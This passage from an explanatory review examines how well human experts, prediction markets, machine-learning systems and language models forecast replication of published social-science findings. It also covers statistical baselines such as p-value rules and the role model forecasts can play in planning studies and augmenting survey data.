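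The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, used structured discussion instead of trading. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each member of a small group first studies the claim alone, then gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of its chance of replicating. The members compare their estimates and reasons and question one another, then each makes a second private estimate. A formula combines these second estimates into one forecast. Members don't have to agree, which makes it easier for someone with a good objection to stick to it.

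In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested this process with 25 people, who each judged 25 claims. Discussion improved 254 of their 625 estimates, worsened 121 and left 250 unchanged. The average forecast was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the claims. Accuracy may be lower for new claims, because these replication results were already public. The organisers had removed ten well-publicised claims and asked people who knew an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but Fraser and colleagues still expected that some participants knew some of the answers.

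### The first markets

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran the first of these markets in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), on replications of 44 studies from leading psychology journals. Each trader received $100 to bet with. The markets correctly predicted 29 of the 41 replications finished in time (71%). The same traders' survey forecasts, collected before the markets opened, were right 58% of the time, and giving more weight to self-declared experts lowered this to 50%. But 25 of the 41 replications failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 61% of the time.

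Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two top economics journals. Eleven (61%) replicated, while the average prediction market price had implied that 75% would. The market predicted 11 of the 18 outcomes correctly, no better than predicting that every experiment would replicate.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these two projects with two later ones. The last column below shows the score from answering "yes" for every study or "no" for every study, whichever was right more often in that project.

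| Findings | Number | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics experiments | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |

Across all 103 findings, the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a difference that could be chance. The markets were too optimistic, with an average price of 0.63 when only 49% of the findings replicated. A low price was therefore more informative than a high one. Of the 31 findings the markets predicted would fail, 28 did, while only about two-thirds of those predicted to succeed did. Wintle and colleagues describe a small test in cancer biology where optimism was worse. Experts predicted success in 73% of their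 forecasts for five studies, and none of the five replicated.

The markets did better in the last two projects, whose replications had more power to detect effects smaller than the original ones. Some of the markets' apparent mistakes in the first two may therefore have been due to replications that missed a real effect. Dreber and colleagues suggested repeating the replications that failed despite a high market price, to see whether the original finding or the replication was wrong. The projects also differed in other ways, so power may not explain the whole improvement.

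### SCORE

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted a cheaper way to assess thousands of claims. Its SCORE programme drew claims from 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two teams collected human forecasts, and three others built automated methods. The two human forecasting teams were repliCATS and Replication Markets, which used surveys and trading.

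Both human teams assessed 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* compares their forecasts with 37 high-powered replications.

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC (range) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Median accuracy (range) | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

An AUC of 0.76 is well above the 0.5 for guessing, so the forecasters could tell stronger claims from weaker ones.

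But 37 replications are too few to measure this ability precisely. An accuracy of 73% is 27 correct out of 37, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 85%. For 68%, or 25 out of 37, the interval is about 51% to 80%. The teams differ by only two correct forecasts, so these results can't show which method is better. The interval for the AUC is also wide, at roughly 0.60 to 0.92 if about half the claims replicated.

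The ranges in the table are narrower because they appear to reflect only the different ways of combining the same people's forecasts, not chance variation in which claims the replicators tested. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset includes 38 of these methods. Picking the best one after seeing 37 outcomes would reward luck, so the medians are fairer than the top scores.

Forecasters had also predicted replication rates for whole fields before they saw any of the claims. In the 2020 paper by Gordon and colleagues, their average forecast for the whole programme was 49%, the same as the share of papers that later replicated. They did worse on individual fields, expecting economics to have the highest rate (58%) and psychology and education the lowest (42%). In the results from Tyner and colleagues, education had the highest rate (63%) and economics the lowest (43%). These rates come from only 13 education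 papers and 24 economics papers, so the reversal may be chance, but they don't support the forecasters' ranking.

Experience with this kind of task did not clearly help either. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, groups judged claims from early in the pandemic, and researchers ran 29 new replications. Beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and more experienced participants 61%, but the difference was not significant.

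### Forecasts compared with replications

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) tested markets on classic findings in social psychology and decision-making. Student teams at the University of Hong Kong ran the replications, and traders could read the original articles and the replication plans. Sixteen of the 28 findings (57%) replicated, fewer than the average market price of 0.70 implied. The market predicted 18 outcomes correctly, two more than always predicting success would have. Its Brier score was 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

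The correlation between market prices and replication outcomes was 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69. It was 0.08 in the first round of markets and 0.56 in the second, but the rounds covered just 12 and 16 findings, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that markets have some predictive ability, but that running replications is "much more informative" about whether published findings are credible.

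A short calculation shows why. Let *q* be the chance that a claim is true. If a replication has 90% power, and a false claim has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the original direction, the chance of a successful replication is

0.90*q* + 0.025(1 − *q*).

If this chance is 55%, *q* is 60%. A successful replication would raise *q* to 98%, and a failed one would lower it to 13%. A yes-or-no forecast that is right 73% of the time, whichever way the replication turns out, is much less informative. A "yes" would raise the chance of *replicating* from 55% to 77%, and a "no" would lower it to 31%. That may be enough to decide which claim to test first, but it leaves a lot of doubt about any one claim.

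### What the forecasters appear to use

The repliCATS participants saw each claim's statistical test, effect size and sample size, and said whether they found the claim plausible. Wintle and colleagues analysed the reasons they gave. More accurate participants more often mentioned effect sizes and reputation, such as the reputation of the research field. People who gave a wider range of reasons also tended to be more accurate. The analysis covered only 25 participants, so it is weak evidence about which clues improved their forecasts.

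There is stronger evidence that the papers contain useful clues. In the economics experiments, Camerer and colleagues found that replication was more strongly related to *p*-values and sample sizes than to the traders' beliefs. A study's *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Seven of the eight original findings with a *p*-value below 0.01 replicated.

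The four pooled projects show the same pattern. In the 2021 analysis by Gordon and colleagues, about 74% of findings with a *p*-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with higher values. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets were. *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a post on a research-methods blog, likewise argues that simple statistical rules do nearly as well as markets and are much easier to apply to thousands of articles. The traders had links to the original papers, so either they gave the *p*-values too little weight or their other information added little.

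The thousand-study example from earlier helps explain why *p*-values are informative. We can divide its 215 significant results by the strength of the evidence:

| *p*-value | Real effects | False positives | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 or less | 83 | 3.5 | 96% |
| Between 0.005 and 0.05 | 97 | 31.5 | 75% |

About one in ten false positives would fall in the top row, compared with almost half of the significant results from real effects. The contrast between actual studies is sharper, probably in part because researchers who try several analyses have a reason to stop at the first one with a p-value below 0.05, which leaves many doubtful results just under that threshold. Significant results from small samples deserve similar suspicion because their effect sizes tend to be more exaggerated.

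Published papers therefore contain evidence of how reliable they are. Selective publication hides the studies that failed, but readers can still see whether a published result barely reached significance or reached it easily. They can use this difference to partly correct for the exaggeration in the literature without new data. In principle, a model that has learned from the same papers could too.

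### Forecasting without a result

People who forecast a replication have already seen the original study's reported result, *R*, so they can estimate the true effect, *θ*, from both the study's description, *d*, and that result: E[*θ* | *d*, *R*]. Someone who forecasts a new study has only the description and has to estimate E[*θ* | *d*].

Suppose the reading programme's first study found a gain of 0.28 SD among 400 pupils, with a *p*-value of 0.005. Someone forecasting a replication can ask whether the gain is believable and how strong the evidence is. Before the first study, a forecaster could consider the planned sample size, the plausibility of the idea and the record of similar programmes, but not the observed gain or the *p*-value, and the *p*-value predicted replications as well as the markets did.

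Dreber and colleagues worked backwards from their market prices to estimate that the typical psychology hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before the original study and a 56% chance after its positive result. The 9% depends on how often false hypotheses produce positive results. For example, suppose a hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true after a positive result from a study with 60% power. Its chance beforehand was 11% if the false-positive rate was 5%, or 27% if flexible analysis raised that rate to 15%. In both cases, someone forecasting a new study starts with much less information than the replication traders had.

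## Can AI tell which published findings will replicate?

People can partly tell which findings will replicate, and AI systems have so far been less reliable at it. Adam Russell, the DARPA programme manager who proposed SCORE, imagined a kind of credit score for science, according to The New York Times (2026). Three teams built automated systems to predict replication, but none of the systems could distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not. Teams in a later public competition did better, but not consistently.

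### Systems that learned expert opinion

The three systems were Synthetic Markets (Pennsylvania State University), MACROSCORE (University of Southern California) and A+ (TwoSix Technologies). *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes their methods, which included prediction markets whose traders were all computer programs, models based on measurable features of a paper, and analyses of how a paper's argument fits together. SCORE had human forecasts for thousands of claims but replication results for only a small share of them, and the teams designed their systems to predict the experts' assessments.

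The systems' scores matched the distribution of expert judgements modestly well, but they were no guide to which claims would replicate. A short calculation shows how both can happen. The AUC of 0.76 that SCORE's human forecasters achieved corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between their forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose a system's scores have a correlation of 0.40 with those forecasts, and the system knows nothing about replication beyond what it learned from them. Its correlation with the outcomes is then

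0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18,

which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60. A test on a few dozen replications could easily fail to distinguish that from guessing.

The system could also copy the experts' mistakes. For example, they had high expectations for economics, which had the lowest replication rate in SCORE's small sample. A system that learned to score economics papers highly would agree more with the experts but predict replications less well. A model trained on journal abstracts has a similar problem, because it learns what authors reported. The systems discussed here learned what readers thought of such reports, which is one step further from the true effect.

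Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science and helped lead SCORE, told The New York Times that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but was far from accurate enough to use on its own.

### Earlier predictors and their critics

SCORE's result was disappointing partly because earlier machine-learning studies had looked promising. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, used simple features of past studies to predict replication with 70% accuracy and an AUC of 0.77. Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, reported accuracies of 65% to 78% on papers outside the training data, about as good as prediction markets. Their model did better when trained on a paper's text than on its reported statistics. They found no evidence that it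 relied on a paper's topic, its journal or words such as "remarkable".

In 2023, the same three researchers trained a model on 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) reported 37 duplicate entries among the 388. Duplicates can inflate a test score because the same paper may appear in both the training and the test data. But when Mottelson and Kontogiorgos removed them and adjusted the model, its AUC was 0.76, slightly above the original 0.74, so the duplicates did not explain the original score.

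Their other finding, that the model's scores were related to writing style, is harder to dismiss. Scores rose with the number of nouns in a paper, and 75 of 220 common measures of language were significantly related to the scores, when chance alone would produce about 11. Five remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Style might help predict replication, for example if careful researchers describe their methods in more detail. But it also differs between journals and subfields, so a link between style and replication in one may not hold in another.

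AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* makes this objection and adds that authors could easily change their style to get a better score. The blog's writers had joined other researchers in a letter arguing that the model's training papers came mostly from prestigious journals and were important enough for someone to have replicated them, unlike most of the 14,000 papers it scored. The model's developers answered both groups of critics in Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*. SCORE's claims came from 62 journals in many fields, so the programme's poor results are at least consistent with the critics' warning that such models would not transfer to papers unlike those they were trained on.

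### A formula that needs only p-values

Any AI system that predicts which findings will replicate should have to beat a simple statistical rule. Vu and Faridani (2026) provide a good one in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* They use the spread of published results in a field, corrected for publication bias, to estimate how large true effects in that field tend to be. From this they calculate the chance that a finding with a given *p*-value will be significant again in a replication. They compared the rule with prediction markets on 70 replications.

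| Brier score | *p*-value formula | Prediction markets |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 0.188 | 0.226 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| All, with equal weight for each field | 0.216 | 0.220 |

The overall difference is too small to matter with 70 replications. The formula and the 0.005 cut-off described earlier each used only one number per study, and both did about as well as the traders.

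Publication bias also distorts predictions of replication less than forecasts of new studies. In the thousand-study example, 96% of the significant results with a *p*-value of 0.005 or less reflected real effects. If journals rejected half of those results at random, 96% of the rest would still reflect real effects. Vu and Faridani prove more generally that if publication depends only on the *p*-value, selective publication changes how many published findings have each *p*-value but not how often findings with that *p*-value replicate.

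The formula predicts that results that barely reach significance are unlikely to replicate. A finding with a *p*-value of 0.05 would replicate 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the field, if the replication had the same sample size as the original. Replicators usually recruit more people, which improves the odds.

### Markets with human and artificial traders

If people and programs notice different things about a paper, a market that includes both might beat either alone. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, using artificial traders trained on the outcomes of 402 replications. Each trader represented one past study and specialised in betting either for or against replication. It bought contracts on a new claim when the new paper resembled its own study on 41 features, such as sample statistics, author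 details and funding. In training, profitable traders stayed in the market and produced slightly altered copies of themselves, while the others dropped out.

In April 2023, the researchers ran 12-hour markets on 30 further claims from SCORE, five from each of six fields. Nobody had published the outcomes, so the 97 human participants could not look them up. They received the papers two days in advance and had $25 to bet on each claim. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between the final price and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0).

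| Field | Replicated | Programs only | People and programs | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 3 of 5 | 0.452 | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Sociology | 3 of 5 | 0.472 | 0.424 | 0.536 |
| Psychology | 2 of 5 | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.378 |
| Marketing | 3 of 5 | 0.430 | 0.490 | – |
| Political science | 3 of 5 | 0.480 | 0.386 | – |
| Education | 3 of 5 | 0.458 | 0.488 | – |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the others, but their table does not support this. People alone did much better than the mixed markets in psychology, and programs alone did better in marketing and education. With five claims per field, most of these differences could be due to chance. The mixed market's lead over people in sociology depends on a single price in the human-only market. A crowdsourced review on the preprint-review site PREreview points out that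 the paper lists this price as 0.23 but records the market's prediction as "replicated". If the price was actually 0.77, the human error would fall from 0.536 to 0.428, almost the same as the mixed market's.

According to the same review, the programs-only market predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, at prices between about 0.61 and 0.76. Only 17 did, so it was right 17 times, compared with 16 for the mixed market. Even absolute error is a poor measure here, since it rewards overconfidence. Giving every claim a 100% chance of replicating would have led to an average error of 13/30 ≈ 0.43, which is lower than the average for either kind of market that included programs.

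Calculated from the published prices, the Brier scores across the 30 claims were 0.249 for the programs alone and 0.246 for the mixed market, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The programs had been trained on actual replications, so training on expert opinion cannot be the only reason that automated systems have struggled. The training set may have been a poor match for these claims, with 252 psychology studies but only six from political science and five from education. But the programs did worst in psychology, where they had the most examples.

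### Rerunning a study without new participants

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four language models answer the questions from 14 psychology experiments as if they were participants, with 1,000 simulated responses for each set-up. They predicted that a study would replicate if the simulated answers showed the original effect. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated with human participants.

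Mistral 7B, a small open model, had the best result at a standard setting. It produced usable answers for 11 studies and predicted that six would replicate. Five of those six had, and it missed two others that had replicated. Saynova and colleagues summarise this as an F1 score of 0.77, which combines the share of positive predictions that were right (5/6) with the share of replicable studies that the model found (5/7). Predicting replication for all 11 studies would have scored 0.78.

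By plain accuracy, the model did slightly better than that rule, with eight correct compared with seven. However, some of its correct predictions of failure may have come from a fault in the method. The simulated participants sometimes all gave the same answer, and Saynova and colleagues counted these cases as failed replications because there was no effect to measure. The models were also all from 2024 or earlier, and the replication results had been public for years.

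A language model can also reanalyse a study's original data, as *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* did for 180 papers. This can reveal that a reported number does not follow from the data, but repeating the calculation will also reproduce a chance result. According to the Center for Open Science, SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a paper that passes such a check may still fail to replicate.

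### A public competition

The Center for Open Science ran the largest test so far, a competition in three rounds. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. For each claim, they received details of the article, the result that replicators had tested and, where available, its effect size and *p*-value. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (*p* = 0.006). The teams scored each claim's chance of replicating from 0 to 1.

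The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports the first round, in which teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training and were tested on 132 SCORE claims whose outcomes were not yet public. No team beat the score of 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though all of them beat random numbers, which would score 0.33 on average. A forecaster without useful information can easily do worse than 0.25 by being too bold. For example, assigning 30% and 70% at random would score 0.29 on average.

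| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of claims | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Most trusted fifth that replicated | – | 78% | 61% |
| Least trusted fifth that replicated | – | 33% | 29% |
| Gap between these fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

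*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers' preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, which closed in January 2026. Median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. In the organisers' assessment, the top models did as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. In the third round, on health studies, the teams could still tell stronger claims from weaker ones, but nearly half of the teams scored worse than they would have by forecasting 50% for every claim.

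These figures slightly overstate the teams' accuracy, because the Center for Open Science let each team submit up to three sets of scores and counted only the best one. With few claims, which set scores best depends partly on luck. If a forecaster gives each of 41 claims either a 30% or a 70% chance of replicating, and is on the right side 60% of the time, their Brier score has a standard error of about 0.03. Many of the third-round teams' scores could therefore have fallen on either side of 0.25 by chance.

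### The three parts of a Brier score

A Brier score can get worse for different reasons, and splitting it into parts helps to find the cause. Sort the claims into groups that received the same forecast. Let *b* be the overall replication rate, *w* a group's share of the claims, *f* its forecast and *r* the rate at which its claims replicated. Then

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) − Σ *w*(*r* − *b*)² + Σ *w*(*f* − *r*)².

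The first term is uncertainty, which depends only on the claims and is highest when half of them replicate. The second is resolution, which measures how much the groups' replication rates differ from the average. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The last term is the calibration error, which is zero if the claims in every group replicate exactly as often as forecast.

In round two, the top fifth replicated at 78% and the bottom fifth at 33%. If the remaining claims replicated at 55.5%, the overall rate was also 55.5%, and

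- uncertainty = 0.555 × 0.445 ≈ 0.247
- resolution = 0.2 × 0.225² + 0.2 × 0.225² ≈ 0.020.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have scored 0.247 − 0.020 = 0.227. The Center for Open Science says that automated prediction needs to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research. To reach that with the same three groups, the top fifth would have to replicate about 90% of the time and the bottom fifth about 21%. (A strong team could have beaten 0.227 in practice, because the rates of 78% and 33% combine all the teams' best entries, and some models may also have distinguished among the middle claims.)

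### Why round two improved and round three slipped

Before the second round, the organisers released the outcomes of the 132 first-round claims. Teams could now train on examples from the same programme, with the same kinds of papers and replication methods as the claims they had to predict. The eight returning teams also had time to improve their methods, and seven new teams joined. The results do not show how much each change affected the second-round scores. Teams could measure the effect of the new training data by retraining their second-round models without the 132 outcomes and scoring them again.

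Knowing that about half of SCORE's claims replicate helps a team avoid extreme forecasts, but it does not help rank one claim above another. The rankings improved too, so the models must have learned something about which claims replicate, whether from the papers' statistics, subject or style.

In the third round, the replications came from a separate project on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science suggests that calibration worsened partly because teams had learned to expect a replication rate of about 55%, but only 46% of the new claims replicated. The rates were especially disappointing for the claims that teams were most confident about. The Center considers the loss of calibration more important than the loss of resolution, which it calls modest.

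The drop in resolution may matter more than this suggests. The gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank by less than a third, from 45 points to 32, but resolution depends on squared differences, so it fell by about half. The calculation used for round two gives a resolution of only about 0.010 for round three. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then have scored about 0.24, only about 0.01 better than a constant forecast of 50%. Forecasts that were all nine points too high would add 0.09² ≈ 0.008 to the score, removing most of that advantage.

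A model that works on one set of replications may therefore need recalibrating for the next. This is fairly easy, since a few dozen outcomes from the new field would give a rough estimate of its average replication rate. Teaching the model to recognise which findings are sound is harder, because it requires better information about individual claims.

### How much better could a model do?

Replication outcomes depend partly on luck, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If a true correlation is 0.10, a replication with SCORE's median sample size has a 65% chance of reaching significance. Even someone who knew the true correlation could do no better than forecast 65%, for an average Brier score of 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.23. Claims whose true effect is zero or large are much easier for a forecaster who knows the effect, so a score below 0.20 is still possible across a mixed set of claims.

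In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) concludes from simulations based on SCORE that one original study and one replication, at typical sample sizes, often contain too little information to tell whether the replication succeeded. Methods that combined the two results and corrected for bias in the original found evidence of an effect in 59% to 81% of SCORE's pairs, depending on the method, while 55% of claims passed the usual test. A model that gave a high chance to a claim on which these methods and the usual test disagreed might have been right about the effect and still lost points.

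The competition's final round ended in June 2026, before the release of the strongest current models. The Center promised a fuller analysis for the autumn, but it had apparently not appeared by early December. The Center's posts compare the teams only with constant and random guesses, so it is unclear whether even the successful second-round models had learned more than how to predict replication from a *p*-value. A fair test of newer models should therefore include the *p*-value formula as a baseline, and it needs fresh replications because SCORE's outcomes are now public.

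## When should a researcher rely on a model's forecast?

Automated forecasts can't yet settle whether a published finding will replicate, but some other uses need much less accuracy. A model that doubles every effect can still pick the best of ten reading programmes, though it would badly mislead someone deciding how large a trial should be.

### What each use requires

| Use | What the forecast has to get right | Error that does little harm | Error that does real harm |
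|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking candidate treatments | Order | Inflating every effect by the same factor | Underrating unfamiliar treatments |
| Planning a sample size | Size of the effect | Random errors much smaller than the effect | Exaggeration |
| Deciding whether to run a study | Probability of each outcome | Small errors far from the point where the decision changes | Overconfidence |
| Judging a published claim | Chance of replication | Equal optimism about every claim, if the aim is only to choose which to recheck | Sharing the original study's bias |

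Bansal and colleagues give a formula for how much a model's ranking helps in choosing an idea. If forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks first achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. For their machine-learning experiments, the formula gives 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, compared with 0% for picking at random.

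A researcher who can test several treatments cheaply and expand only the best may care more about how large a treatment's effect could be than about its average effect. Vivalt found that ranking effects by the 90th percentile of the forecast, instead of the mean, would replace 21% to 40% of the effects in the top tenth. However, a high 90th percentile may only mean that the trial is small and its result will be noisy.

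Good accuracy across many studies also does not guarantee a useful forecast for a particular trial. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) had models simulate the participants in two field trials of ways to encourage Covid vaccination. In the Swedish trial, a payment of about $24 raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

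Models trained on a pilot sample from the trial itself estimated effects of 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the pilot's raw difference of 1.6. Across the five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for predicting no effect every time. These were older or fairly small models, and they simulated participants instead of forecasting effects directly. The trials were also too noisy to show that the models had learned nothing. But a researcher with a pilot would have gained little from adding these models.

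Deciding whether to run a study requires a probability and a rough idea of the possible gains and losses. Suppose the school district would gain $600,000 from adopting the reading programme if it works and lose $400,000 if it doesn't. Without a trial, the district should adopt the programme if the chance that it works is above 40%. A trial that would settle whether the programme works costs $100,000.

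If the programme has a 30% chance of working, the district would not adopt it untested, so the trial offers a 30% chance of gaining $600,000. That is worth $180,000, which is more than the trial costs. At 10%, the trial is worth only $60,000. At 90%, the district would adopt the programme anyway, so the trial offers a 10% chance of avoiding a $400,000 loss, which is worth $40,000. The trial is worth running when the chance is between about 17% and 75%. A forecast of 10% when the right answer is 30% would therefore lead to the trial being wrongly cancelled, even if the model ranks programmes accurately.

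A model's forecast helps a researcher judge a published claim only if it adds information beyond the paper's *p*-value, which already predicts replication about as well as prediction markets do.

### Planning for twice the true effect

Suppose a model forecasts that the programme will raise scores by 0.20 SD, twice the true effect of 0.10 SD. GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments were too large by about the same factor. Halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so researchers who trust the forecast will recruit 400 pupils per group, a quarter of the 1,600 they need.

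With 400 pupils per group, the study's power is only 29%. If it does find a significant benefit, the estimate will average about 0.18 SD, because only overestimates reach significance in a study this small. That is close to the forecast of 0.20 SD, so the researchers might conclude that the model was right.

Even a forecast that is right on average can leave a study too small. Suppose the model forecasts 0.10 SD, and the true effect is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. With 1,600 pupils per group, power is 29% if the effect is 0.05 and 99% if it is 0.15, for an average of 64% instead of the planned 80%. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter. If the district would not pay for a gain below 0.10 SD, the researchers need 1,600 pupils per group even if the model forecasts 0.20.

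### Adding forecasts to human data

The safest use of a model is to make data from real people more precise. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a state wants the average reading score of its 100,000 pupils but can test only 400.

1. The model predicts every pupil's score from existing records. The predictions average 540.
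2. The state tests 400 pupils chosen at random. Their actual scores average 515.
3. The model's predictions for those 400 pupils averaged 545, so they were 30 points too high.
4. The state subtracts 30 from 540 and estimates the average at 510.

The estimate is lower than the tested pupils' average of 515 because the records suggest that these pupils were slightly stronger than the rest. In symbols, with *f* for a prediction, *y* for an actual score, *N* pupils in the full group and *n* in the tested sample, the estimate is

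(1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*),

where the first sum covers the full group and the second covers the sample. On average, the first term equals E[*f*] and the second equals E[*y*] − E[*f*]. They add up to E[*y*], the true average, even if the predictions are terrible. This holds only if the sample is random and comes from the same population as the full group, and if the model did not learn from the sample's scores.

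The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions track the scores. When *N* is very large, the variance of the estimate is Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*, compared with Var(*y*)/*n* for the sample average alone. If the predictions are on the right scale and have a correlation of *ρ* with the scores, then

Var(*y* − *f*) = (1 − *ρ*²) · Var(*y*).

This is why a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a quarter. The reduction is smaller when the model makes fewer predictions. With only three untested people per tested person, the same correlation cuts the variance by at most 19%.

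Poor predictions leave the estimate unbiased but can make it noisier. If they vary as much as the scores and are uncorrelated with them, the variance doubles. Statisticians can prevent most of this added noise by multiplying the predictions by a weight that shrinks towards zero when the predictions are uninformative, but they have to estimate the weight from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that with normally distributed data the weighted version beats the plain sample average only if the correlation between predictions and scores exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), or 0.10 for a sample of 102.

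Using the same people to choose the weight and to estimate the average also tends to make the margin of error look too small. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the sample in half and using each half to choose the weight for the other. In the same example, splitting the sample raises the required correlation to about 0.14.

Researchers running an experiment can measure outcomes for some participants, generate predictions for all of them, and estimate the treatment effect with the same kind of correction. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* derives estimators for this design that stay unbiased in small samples and provides software for dividing a budget between human data and predictions.

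Gains in practice have been modest. Wei and Zhu tested 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, using census data for the wider population. Conventional statistical models trained on survey data gave gains equivalent to adding 7% to 12% more respondents, which correspond to correlations of about 0.26 to 0.33 by the formula above. Language models gave smaller gains.

In Batistoni and colleagues' Swedish trial, the best gain was 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants. It came from the answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccines, and an ordinary regression on those answers did almost as well. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced each predicted probability with a simulated yes or no. In Ghana, where people in the same village tended to make the same choice about vaccination, no gain was distinguishable from zero. Spreading the measured participants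 across more villages would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41% without any model.

### When forecasts choose the experiments

Most evidence on using forecasts to choose experiments comes from AI research, where researchers can often run the rejected options too. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that predicts which programs will do best, then runs them to check. It reached good solutions six times faster than agents that relied on running their candidate programs, and its results were 6% better.

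Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much a laboratory's own records help a model forecast results. They collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, including failures, and asked Claude Opus 5 to forecast the results of others. In five research settings, records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between forecasts and results from 0.51 to 0.77. Among 13 models compared in one of these settings, the weakest with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62).

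The better forecasts also led to better choices. When the model picked 24 experiments over eight rounds, the records increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%, compared with 11.6% for records from other settings. These figures are averages over only five runs in one setting.

Simple methods competed well with Claude. One of them predicts a result by averaging the results of the most similar past experiments. When its records came from the same setting, it ranked new experiments better than Claude did without records in four cases out of five. It did poorly when the records came from other settings. For one change to a training method, it forecast an improvement of 0.018 because similar changes had helped other systems. But the new system already used a version of that method, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude, without any records, forecast a loss of 0.035.

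*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested agents that both invented experiments and forecast their results. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments, and estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold they had set. Other AI systems then attempted every experiment and judged its value.

The agents' forecasts beat a base rate, with a Brier score of 0.192 compared with 0.240, but their rankings were less useful. An agent's first choice was the most valuable of its five experiments 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Picking the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well as picking the one it ranked first. The agents also favoured experiments that were likely to pass. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. But a failed experiment can still be worth running, since reviewers judged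 the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds.

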